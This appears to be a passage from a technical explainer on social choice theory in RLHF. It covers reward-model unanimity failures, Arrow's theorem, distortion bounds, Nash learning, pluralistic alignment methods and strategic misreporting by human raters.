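Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently. They calculate scores from a limited set of parameters, which lets them judge answers that no rater has seen, but changing one score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of numbers called features and score it by a weighted sum of them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, they proved that such a model can reverse a unanimous preference.

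Following their construction, suppose the features are warmth and detail. Seventy raters like both equally. Thirty others want less warmth and don't care about detail. The developer has three answers, with warmth and detail of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The seventy rank them in that order and the thirty in the opposite order, so every pair splits 70–30. The best-fitting scores are about 1.15, 0.58 and 0. The model can produce these exactly with a weight of 0.58 on warmth and zero on detail.

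Now the developer adds a near-copy of each answer. The copy of the third is slightly less warm and slightly more detailed than the original, at (−0.01, 0.02). All 100 raters prefer this copy. For the seventy, the extra detail outweighs the lost warmth, and the thirty like the lower warmth. But the two answers are so similar that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss, compared with misordering answers that differ more. The fitted weights therefore barely change, and the reward model scores the copy below the original because it is less warm.

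Ge and colleagues prove that a rule will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference if it uses only majority choices and has to produce a ranking that a linear model can represent. They designed a rule that avoids this by considering only rankings that a linear model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. Among those, it favours answers with the most majority wins. If the majority choices form a consistent ranking that the model can represent, the rule reproduces it. Adopting this rule would considerably change current practice, because it searches through rankings, whereas developers train reward models by gradually reducing a loss.

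Using a bigger model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on its parameters. In their examples, all the raters agree on one pair of answers and split two-thirds to one-third on every other pair, yet the fitted model gets the agreed pair wrong. The examples need more answers as the model grows, from 8 answers to one request for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

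These theorems show that bad datasets exist, but not how common they are. They also assume that the features stay fixed while the developer trains the scoring part on top, though many developers train both together. The reversed pair in the worked example differs so little that the mistake would do hardly any harm. The failure matters mostly because it means a developer can't conclude that a reward model respects unanimity just because Borda's method does.

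Unanimity is also rare in a large pool of raters, but it should be more common when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that preferred the worse answer would be clearly wrong by the developer's own standards. Hollender and Kraiczy have this case in mind.

One proposed remedy is to change the data. Comparisons between very different answers influence a linear reward model more than comparisons between similar ones, and common kinds of comparison influence it more than rare ones. If the developer evens out both, so that the differences between answers are all the same size and spread equally across every direction, the model always respects unanimity, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. Rescaling the differences is easy, but covering every direction may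 require collecting more comparisons. The proof also applies only to perfectly even data, which no real dataset has.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a richer model, which can tell more answers apart, loses less information about raters' choices but may also have to fit more of these cycles. On real preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. They measured only how well scores fit the comparisons, so their results give little evidence about which raters lose out.

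### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem in social choice, which often comes up in discussions of voting and AI. He proved that when voters may rank three or more options in any way they like, no method of combining their rankings into one group ranking can satisfy all three of the following conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the group's. The group's ordering of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

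A Bradley-Terry fit with free scores respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. In the ten-rater example, A beats B by six to four when the developer compares only those two. If the developer adds enough blunt answers to the comparison, B overtakes A, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Developers are likely to encounter the same failure as sensitivity to near-duplicates.

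Independence is arguably more important here than in politics. An election has an official list of candidates, and it may be reasonable for a third candidate's presence to matter. In RLHF, the third candidate is whatever response the language model happened to write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a related point by Dai and Fleisig, that the model changes as the developer collects data, so the candidates can change too.

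However, we do learn something about A and B from C. Four raters like A even less than the blunt answer, and a rule that satisfies independence must ignore that when ordering A and B. Defenders of Borda's method can reasonably argue that this information is relevant.

B wins in the example because of the method the developer used, and Arrow's theorem didn't make A's loss unavoidable. The theorem assumes that voters might have any combination of rankings, but these raters' rankings have a simple structure. The three answers lie on a line from warm to blunt, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and under them majority preferences never form a cycle (leaving aside exact ties). The developer could therefore follow the majority on every pair, rank A over B over C, and satisfy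 all of Arrow's conditions across every case of this kind. More generally, the theorem doesn't imply that combining preferences is hopeless or that every method is equally bad.

Questions about tone or length may often fit this pattern, with most people preferring some point on a scale. The pattern is less likely when raters weigh several things at once, such as warmth, accuracy and caution, because the answers then don't fit on a single scale.

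Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that turn people's rankings into a single ranking. It doesn't rule out using measurements of how much each person cares, if those can be compared between people. Nor does it rule out letting the model give different answers to different users, or several answers with different probabilities. Each of these options raises its own problems.

### Does RLHF follow majorities after all?

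Xiao and colleagues asked why standard training works so well if it violates so many basic principles of voting. They argue that in practice it does follow the majority. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of answers to a request, though different people may label different pairs. Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model puts a majority winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority's ranking of all the answers if that ranking is consistent.

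The proof works for the same reason that majority labels lead to Copeland's rule. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so Borda's method and Copeland's give the same ranking. Having only one label per pair is fairly realistic, since a second would double the cost of labelling.

But each "majority" in this theorem is one rater's choice. Suppose the developer draws one of the ten raters at random for each pair, independently. A beats B with probability 0.6 and beats C with probability 0.6, so it wins both contests 36% of the time. B always beats C, so it comes first whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. The condition holds every time, yet A, which most raters prefer to each alternative, comes first less often than B.

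A developer might instead give all the answers to one request to the same rater. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where each rater ranked four to nine answers at a time. A then comes first 60% of the time and B 40%, depending on who did the ranking. The reward model reproduces that person's ranking, which is a much weaker result than following the majority of the pool of raters.

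A deeper difficulty is that a reward model doesn't learn each request separately. Suppose 1,000 users are all nervous about presentations, each with their own request and their own versions of A, B and C. The developer again gets one label for each pair. Across the dataset, warm answers beat mixed ones about 600 times and blunt ones about 600 times, while mixed answers beat blunt ones all 1,000 times. If the model learns one general score for each style, the proportions are the same as in the ten-rater example, so it ranks the mixed answer first. Even if the condition holds for every request, then, the majority winner can still lose in the general pattern that the model learns and applies to new users.

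The condition also requires a label for every pair of answers to a request. Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some pairs get more comparisons than others, the fitted model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Datasets with only two answers per request avoid this problem, but they leave little to rank.

Xiao and colleagues concede that the agreement with majorities is "largely incidental" and comes from limits on cost. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they recommend taking the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows the majority of the people who labelled each pair, provided it is flexible enough to give each answer its own score. But if 60% of people prefer A to B, the majority of three labels favours A only 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single label. Identifying a 60–40 majority reliably takes many more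 labels.

Their explanation may not be needed. Halpern and colleagues observe that RLHF has succeeded empirically on tasks where raters largely agree, and that when raters agree, Borda's method, Copeland's and most other sensible rules pick the same answer. A good record on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of how RLHF performs when raters are split six to four.

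## What comparisons leave out: strength of preference and minority losses

Comparisons record which answer each rater chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. When the ten raters split six to four between the warm answer A and the mixed answer B, the labels are 60:40 however much each rater gains or loses. If each of the six gains 1 from getting A instead of B and each of the other four loses 1, A is better by 2 in total (6 − 4). If each of the four loses 3, perhaps because soothing words make them panic more, A is worse by 6 (6 − 12).

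A developer who wants to maximise welfare, the average benefit people get from the model's behaviour, should choose A in the first case and B in the second, but can't tell from the labels which case applies.

Real raters are less consistent than this. They choose more erratically when they care less, so their labels carry a little information about strength of preference. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own private scores, a rater with a gap of 1 between the two answers picks their favourite 73% of the time, and one with a gap of 3 picks it 95% of the time. A then gets 55% of the labels if the four lose 1 each and 46% if they lose 3 each, so the labels now favour the better answer in both cases.

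But choice probabilities reveal less about the strength of preferences as those preferences get stronger. Tripling the gap again, from 3 to 9, only raises the probability from 95% to 99.99%. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that unless choice probabilities rise in a straight line with benefit, two populations can produce the same win rates and still differ in welfare, even with only two answers to choose from.

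### How much welfare a rule can lose

A developer who can't be sure of finding the best answer might settle for a rule that never does very badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure from voting theory called distortion to assess how badly a rule can do. Distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1. If six of ten raters prefer answer A by 1 point each, the other four prefer B by 3 points each, and each rater's less-liked answer is worth 0, then A has an average benefit of 0.6 and B has 1.2. A rule that picks A therefore has a distortion of at least 2.

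How bad the worst case gets depends on how precisely raters' choices follow their preferences. Write k for this precision. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the drift penalty.) If u(y) is a rater's benefit from answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

P(the rater prefers y to z) = σ(k × (u(y) − u(z)))

The parameter k measures how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. At k = 0, every choice is a coin flip. If raters pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. When k is very large, raters always follow even their faintest preference, so faint and strong preferences produce the same labels. Slightly erratic raters therefore reveal more about welfare than perfectly consistent ones.

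Some loss is unavoidable if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With k at 4.6, the minority picks the special answer 99% of the time, but the majority rejects it only 61% of the time, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has about 2.3 times the welfare of any other, but if there are many answers, no rule can do better than chance at picking it.

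Gölz and colleagues prove that in general no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6 and close to k/2 when k is large. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. For a rater who is nearly indifferent, an extra 0.01 of benefit changes the choice probability by about 0.0115. Averaged over the whole range from 0 to 1, it changes it by only 0.0049. Small benefits to many people can therefore count 2.34 times as much in the win rates as the same total benefit to a few.

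RLHF can do worse than this minimum. With no limit on drift, it moves towards the answer with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 5.5 when k is 4.6. For large k, its worst-case distortion is at least about k, twice that minimum. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

A limit on drift can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with k. For example, 100 people might be choosing among three answers: a favourite, a fallback and a niche answer. Of these people, 96 value the favourite at 1, the fallback at 0.22 and the niche answer at 0. The other four value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. The favourite makes up 99% of the answers in the comparison data, so the other two are nearly always compared with it, and nearly always lose. But the four reliably pick the niche answer over the favourite,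 so the niche answer wins 4.9% of the time and the fallback 4.6%. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer higher, even though the fallback would win 70% of direct comparisons between the two.

This matters when the starting language model almost never writes the favourite and the limit on drift keeps it rare. Training then pushes the model towards the niche answer, with a welfare of 0.04, instead of the fallback, with 0.21.

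The example requires the answers in the comparison data to look very different from those the starting model writes. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may create a mismatch like this, though probably a milder one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the data matches the starting model's answers. They also show that if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion may have no upper limit.

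Distortion also depends on what counts as zero benefit. If each of the ten raters also got a benefit of 5 from receiving any answer, choosing A over B would still reduce the benefit by 0.6 per person, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.1. Distortion is useful for comparing rules on the same scale, but it is less useful for judging how much users would notice the difference.

### Majority cycles and Nash learning

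The method with the lowest possible distortion doesn't assign scores to answers. It came from work on a different problem, the majority cycles mentioned in the last section.

Suppose ten raters compare three answers to the nervous presenter: a pep talk, a rehearsal plan and a breathing exercise. Four raters rank the pep talk first, the plan second and the exercise third. Three rank the plan first, the exercise second and the pep talk third, and three rank the exercise first, the pep talk second and the plan third. The pep talk beats the plan 7–3, the plan beats the exercise 7–3, and the exercise beats the pep talk 6–4. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

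Dong and colleagues use a similar cycle to show why no scores can match such results. A 7–3 win requires a score gap of log(7/3), or 0.85, and a 6–4 win requires 0.41. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.1, but the gaps around a cycle of any three scores add up to zero. The reward model ranks the pep talk first because it has the best average win rate (55%, against 50% for the plan and 45% for the exercise). With a weak drift penalty, the language model would give nearly everyone a pep talk, although six of the ten raters prefer the exercise to the pep talk.

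Any fixed choice has this problem, since a majority always prefers something else. A maximal lottery avoids it by choosing at random, with probabilities that no rival can beat on average. To find them, let a, b and c be the chances of the pep talk, the plan and the exercise. The margins, wins minus losses as a share of raters, are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 going round the circle. Now check each rival in turn:

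- A rival that always gives the pep talk gains 0.4 against the plan and loses 0.2 against the exercise. It doesn't come out ahead if 0.4b ≤ 0.2c.
- A rival that always gives the plan doesn't come out ahead if 0.4c ≤ 0.4a.
- A rival that always gives the exercise doesn't come out ahead if 0.2a ≤ 0.4b.

Together these conditions require a = c = 2b, so the lottery gives the pep talk 40% of the time, the plan 20% and the exercise 40%. If one answer is a majority winner, the lottery always gives it.

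Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. Because it compares answers directly, it can represent cyclic preferences. The language model then plays against versions of itself. Each side generates an answer, the preference model compares the two, and training makes the winning kind of answer more likely. The drift penalty applies to both sides. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no rival can do better than a tie. For one request with a short list of answers and no drift penalty, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

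Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on drift. In their proof, the trained model at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest welfare. It therefore has at least 1/2.34 of that rival's welfare when k is 4.6, by the comparison of slopes above.

This guarantee covers the worst case, so RLHF can still do better in a particular case. When the same ten raters also consider the blunt answer C, RLHF ranks B first, while Nash learning gives A every time because A is the majority winner. If the four lose 3 each from A, B is the better choice. Nash learning protects a minority with a lot at stake no better than any other majority rule does. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note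 that very close paraphrases can.

### Why one comparison per rater is too few

Some developers may care about how benefits are shared as well as their average. In an example from the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a benefit of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. So would anyone who multiplies benefits instead of adding them, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

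One comparison per rater can't show how strongly people prefer an answer. The labels split 50–50 if everyone is indifferent between two answers, and also if half the raters strongly want one and half strongly want the other. In the first case either answer is fine for everybody, but in the second either one badly disappoints half the people.

A second comparison from each rater can show whether raters are indifferent or split into two firm camps, provided the developer records who gave which label. Suppose raters compare a warm answer with a blunt one on two different requests. If they are all indifferent and choose at random, about half will pick the warm answer once and the blunt answer once. Raters in firm camps will pick the same style both times.

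According to the survey, Chidambaram and colleagues and a separate group led by Ge prove a much more general version. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under some further mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to learn how every type of preference is distributed in the population, so the developer can pursue any welfare goal. Other researchers get more information from raters by asking them for the best of three answers or by recording how long they take to decide.

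All these methods need a way to put different people's preferences on one scale. The distortion results assume that everyone has the same precision k. If some raters click carelessly because they are tired or badly paid, their labels look just like those of people who hardly care, and a developer who infers strength of preference from consistency will give their interests too little weight. With more comparisons, the developer could measure each rater's consistency more accurately, but still couldn't tell whether inconsistent labels came from carelessness or weak preferences.

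### What the remedies do to ten raters

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect people whom the usual method leaves worse off. The table applies these protections to answers A and B in the case where each of the four loses 3 from A. Each rater's less-liked answer counts as zero.

| Method | How often the model gives A | Benefit to each of the six | Benefit to each of the four | Welfare (average) |
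|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Maximise welfare | Never | 0 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Help the worst-off group | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Match the raters' split | 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Maximise welfare, with a limit on harm | 25% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| Give each person their favourite | Only to the six | 1 | 3 | 1.80 |

In the fifth row, the limit on harm is that nobody may lose more than 0.25 compared with a coin flip between the two answers. Following the majority, matching the split and personalising don't require knowing how much each person gains or loses. The other three rows apply only if the developer knows these amounts.

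### Helping the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to benefit whichever group of raters is doing worst as much as possible. To form the groups, the developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups settle. During reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the language model to raise that score.

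In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In the data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. The groups' wishes were compatible here, so the minority could be helped with little loss to the majority.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different tastes. As the minority shrank from half of the raters to one in eleven, an ordinary reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. After ordinary RLHF on the most lopsided data, the language model beat its untrained version 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The new method scored 57.5% and 60%.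 But ordinary RLHF with equal groups scored 56% and 52%, so some of the improvement could have come from balancing the data. The test had only 50 prompts, so the difference between 60% and 52% amounts to four prompts. GPT-4's simulated raters also separated cleanly into the right groups after four rounds of sorting, and real people probably wouldn't.

Max-min training can greatly reduce what people outside the worst-off group gain, because it ignores group size. If 99 people gained 1 from A and one person gained 1 from B, the model would give each answer half the time. Max-min training can also favour people who are hard to please. In the table, the model gives A 75% of the time because the six who prefer it gain little even from their favourite, although the four who prefer B care three times as much.

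A more basic problem is that comparison labels don't determine which group is worst off. They fix only the gaps between a reward model's scores, so raising all of one group's scores by the same amount fits the labels equally well but can change which group appears worst off. The developer has to make a further assumption to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and the result may depend heavily on that assumption.

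### Matching the raters' split

A developer could instead try to preserve the disagreement by replacing the single reward model with a small set of weighted models, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the models that score one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer the warm answer, models with 70% of the weight should score it higher.

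The developer needs several labels for each pair, so that it can see the split, but it doesn't need to know who gave which label. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, even for a single request. An approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of models needed to bring the average squared error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

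The researchers also found that the set mostly doesn't need to include models with extreme views. In a perfectly calibrated set, models that disagree with the raters more than five times as often as the best possible single model can have at most a quarter of the weight. Removing them leaves an average squared error of at most 0.06.

They tested the idea on four datasets, three labelled by people and one by other models. They trained up to eight reward models in sequence, each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. On requests not seen in training, sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single model could by only ranking one answer above the other. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split, but a model trained against it with a weak drift penalty would still nearly always give the warm answer.

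The developer can train one language model on each reward model in the set, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. With random choice and a 70–30 split, the 30 people who want bluntness get it 30% of the time instead of never, but the 70 who want warmth get it 70% of the time instead of always, so the chance that a random user gets the answer they prefer falls from 70% to 58%. The weights also reflect how many people hold each preference, not how strongly they hold it, so a small minority that suffers badly from the usual answer still gets it most of the time.

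The individual models may not represent anyone, either. Suppose half the raters want blunt advice about work and half want blunt advice about health. The labels don't show whether these are the same people, so a calibrated set of models could match both splits and still include models whose combination of views nobody holds. The researchers accept this because the information isn't in the data. They also say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer may be better than one that reflects public opinion.

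### Putting a floor under individual losses

A third approach maximises average welfare but forbids large losses for any one person. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure each person's benefit relative to a model that chooses at random between two answers. The developer sets a floor, such as "nobody does worse than with the random model", and finds the highest average benefit that respects it. This is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising a common floor as high as possible gives max-min.

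The floor applies to a person's average over all the requests the model will handle, so someone can lose on tone and make up for it on length. This leaves more room for compromise than the table suggests. If a floor of zero applied to a single question with two opposed camps, the model would have to pick each side's answer half the time, because any lean towards one side would hurt the other.

The researchers tested this on 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers for the Community Alignment dataset. They described each answer by 15 features and estimated from each person's choices how much that person valued each feature. Under both ordinary RLHF and plain welfare maximisation, some people did worse than with a random model. Floors removed those losses, but higher floors lowered average welfare more, and most of the reduction was due to a small number of people with unusual preferences.

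Whether that sacrifice is justified depends on why those people would lose out. A floor makes sense for someone who finds the standard tone distressing, but it would equally protect someone who wants the model to insult other people, unless the developer decides not to count that preference. The benefits are also estimates from a simple model of each person's choices, not measurements of how the answers affected them, so someone could fall below the floor unnoticed if the 15 features don't capture their needs.

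### Giving people different answers

The last row of the table is the best for everyone. It seems to remove the conflict, because the model can give six people A and the other four B, so the ten don't have to agree on one answer.

Companies already have much of what they need to do this, because chatbots store users' settings, instructions and past conversations. Training a separate reward model for every user would take too much data, but a developer can learn a handful of shared reward functions and represent each user by the weight they give to each function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights.

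Personalising by group needs even less from each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as students and night-shift workers. Its method needs only one comparison per user and trains one model that takes all of a user's memberships into account. Groups can't be treated separately because a student who works nights can only get one answer at a time, and treating every combination as its own group would split the data too finely. The method gives every group the distortion guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the drift limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

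They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means it got about 93% of the welfare of its own best fixed choice instead of 78%. Using real ratings matters because they measure strength of preference directly. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership barely predicts what people want, the guarantee is no better than before, and a minority within a group can still lose.

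Coffee is also an ideal case for personalisation, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't make anyone else worse off. Advice about a presentation is similar. Personalisation can remove most of the disagreement about tone, length and other matters of private taste, and a developer that can ask each user what they prefer has little reason to hold a vote.

### Behaviour that has to be the same for everyone

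Many things a model does affect people other than the user. If a user asks for help writing a cruel message to a colleague, giving the user what they want could hurt the colleague. The welfare measures in the coffee experiment and the distortion theorems count only how much each person values the answers, so a developer who maximised them user by user would ignore the colleague's interests.

In other cases, one decision applies to everyone. A model that moderates an online forum either removes a post or leaves it up. The datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied include people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, which can go to only one patient, and which charities should get surplus food.

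Personal reward models can still supply votes. In Freedman's proposal, a group of them acts as a jury. A language model suggests several possible decisions, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff voting, because adding a near-copy of one option doesn't change the outcome. This rule repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. In a small trial with simulated jurors from different centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the result, so even though personalisation gives the developer better votes, the developer still has to decide who votes and how to count them.

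Even private conversations may have wider effects. Both the survey by Halpern and colleagues and the work on calibrated rewards warn that a model which always adapts to its user could reinforce their views and contribute to polarisation. Neither measures how serious this is, but if it is serious, the limits on personalisation also have to be the same for everyone. A user who wants the model to share their contempt for a religious group may see that as a matter of taste, but members of the group may disagree, and the developer can't settle that disagreement by giving each side its own rule.

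## Why a rater may gain by misreporting

So far we have assumed that every rater labels honestly. But when one model serves everyone, raters who care how it behaves have a reason to consider how their labels will affect it, as well as whether those labels are true. Strategic misreporting means giving a label you don't believe because you expect it to push the trained model towards answers you prefer.

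A developer can't recognise strategic misreporting from a single label. Suppose one of the six raters who like warmth marks the blunt answer C above the mixed answer B. They may have been tired and clicked the wrong button, or they may honestly find B's one kind sentence insincere and prefer bluntness. They may also be ranking B low so that the warm answer A wins. Or they may be a saboteur, who wants to damage the model whether or not they get better answers from it.

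More labels would average out careless errors, and honest minority opinions belong in the data. Strategic raters, by contrast, adjust their labels to the aggregation rule, so a different rule might lead them to label honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore argues that developers need to consider raters' incentives before they train the reward model.

### Burying the strongest rival

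Six of the ten raters rank A over B over C, and the other four rank B over C over A. If everyone reports honestly, B comes first with an average win rate of 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

Now three of the six falsely mark C above B. B beats C by seven to three instead of ten to zero, so the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C. A now comes first, so the three raters got their favourite by misreporting a comparison that didn't involve A.

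The table shows what happens as more of the six raters lie, assuming the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the developer trains with β = 5. A's average win rate is 0.6 in every row.

| Raters who lie | B's average win rate | How often the model gives A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 33% | 67% | under 1% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
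| 3 | 0.55 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 76% | 5% | 19% |

A single rater who lies can't put A first but still makes the model give A almost twice as often. If all six lie, the model gives the blunt answer, which they like least, about a fifth of the time. A rater who thinks B is nearly as good as A would have been better off if only three had lied. The four who prefer B can't retaliate, because their honest labels already rank B first and A last.

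The three liars may not have done any harm. They moved the result to A, which most raters wanted, and a developer who took the majority's choice on each pair would have ranked A first without any lies. But if A's win hurts the four much more than it helps the six, the lies reduce welfare. In either case, the result now depends on how many people are willing to lie, which is a poor basis for choosing between A and B.

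To lie well, the raters need to know that B is A's main rival, that C is too weak to win, and that the reward model ranks answers by their average win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues raised the possibility of such misreporting when they showed that RLHF follows Borda's method.

### What strategyproof means

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define the property that would prevent raters from gaining by misreporting. They assume that each rater's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth and detail. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with that rater's real weights, while a strategic rater chooses false weights and labels according to them.

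A training method is strategyproof if

expected benefit from labelling with the real weights ≥ expected benefit from labelling with any false weights

for every rater, whatever labels the other raters give. Both sides measure the benefit by the rater's real weights. A looser version allows a small gain: a method is ε-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than ε by misreporting.

In an equivalent description by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the other raters' labels fix a menu of possible models, and a strategyproof method always gives you the one you like best. Borda's method doesn't always do this. If the other nine label honestly, each of the six could, by misreporting, get a model that gives A 33% of the time, but honest labels get them one that gives A 18% of the time.

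Kleine Buening and colleagues work through a case with two raters and two answers. The feature names, warmth and detail, are added here for illustration. The balanced answer has warmth 1/2 and detail 1/2, and the warm answer has warmth 3/4 and detail 0. Rater 1 cares only about warmth, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about detail, with weights (0, 1). The developer fits a separate reward function to each rater and adds the two together, instead of pooling the labels.

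| Rater 1's report | Total score of balanced answer | Total score of warm answer | Rater 1 really gets | Rater 2 really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1), a lie | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Rater 1 can pretend to dislike detail, which makes the balanced answer look worthless to them. The developer then switches to the warm answer, which raises rater 1's benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the total benefit from 1 to 3/4. If the feedback consists of comparisons, rater 1 would pretend by choosing the less detailed of two equally warm answers, even though they have no preference between them. Someone who truly disliked detail would produce the same labels.

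The same lie works against max-min training, which helps whoever is worst off. Suppose rater 2 now cares about both features, with weights (1/2, 1/2). The balanced answer gives both raters 1/2, while the warm answer gives rater 1 3/4 and rater 2 only 3/8. If both raters label honestly, the developer chooses the balanced answer. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from the balanced answer, so the developer chooses the warm one. Raters can therefore gain by exaggerating how badly an answer serves them.

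Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic rater can ruin the result for the group. For example, 99 raters might each care a little about accuracy, while the hundredth cares only about some other trait. One answer is very accurate. The other isn't accurate at all, but it has a trace of the hundredth rater's trait and many bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the hundredth rater claims to love bullet points as strongly as the method allows, the second answer wins, and the other 99 lose all the accuracy they wanted for the sake of that rater's tiny gain.

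This example depends on the other 99 raters caring very little about accuracy. In the proof, their combined preferences are about as strong as the strongest preference a single rater may claim. If each of them cared that strongly, one liar couldn't outweigh them. So the proof shows that adding up separately fitted rewards can fail badly, but it gives no reason to expect this whenever one rater in a hundred lies.

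### Exaggerating how much you care

Raters can also be truthful about which answer they prefer but lie about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the six each gain 1 from getting A instead of B and the four each lose 1. If the developer asks everyone for these amounts and adds them up, A wins by 6 to 4. If the four claim to lose 3 each, B wins by 12 to 6. The six can then claim 3 as well, and A wins again by 18 to 12. Once everyone claims the largest amount allowed, the totals depend only on how many raters prefer each answer. This is a decent argument for reducing strength ratings to a win or loss before training, as developers commonly do.

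Comparisons without strength ratings don't entirely remove the incentive to exaggerate. Raters choose more consistently when they care more, so they can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they naturally would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always benefits the rater under ordinary RLHF with pooled labels, if each rater's share of the labels is the same for every kind of request and the training requests match those the model receives later. Under these conditions, the trained model's effect on people is the average of the effects that each rater's reported preferences would have had on their own, so a rater who reports stronger preferences moves that average further in their favor. A slightly larger exaggeration always helps the rater slightly more, so there is no best amount.

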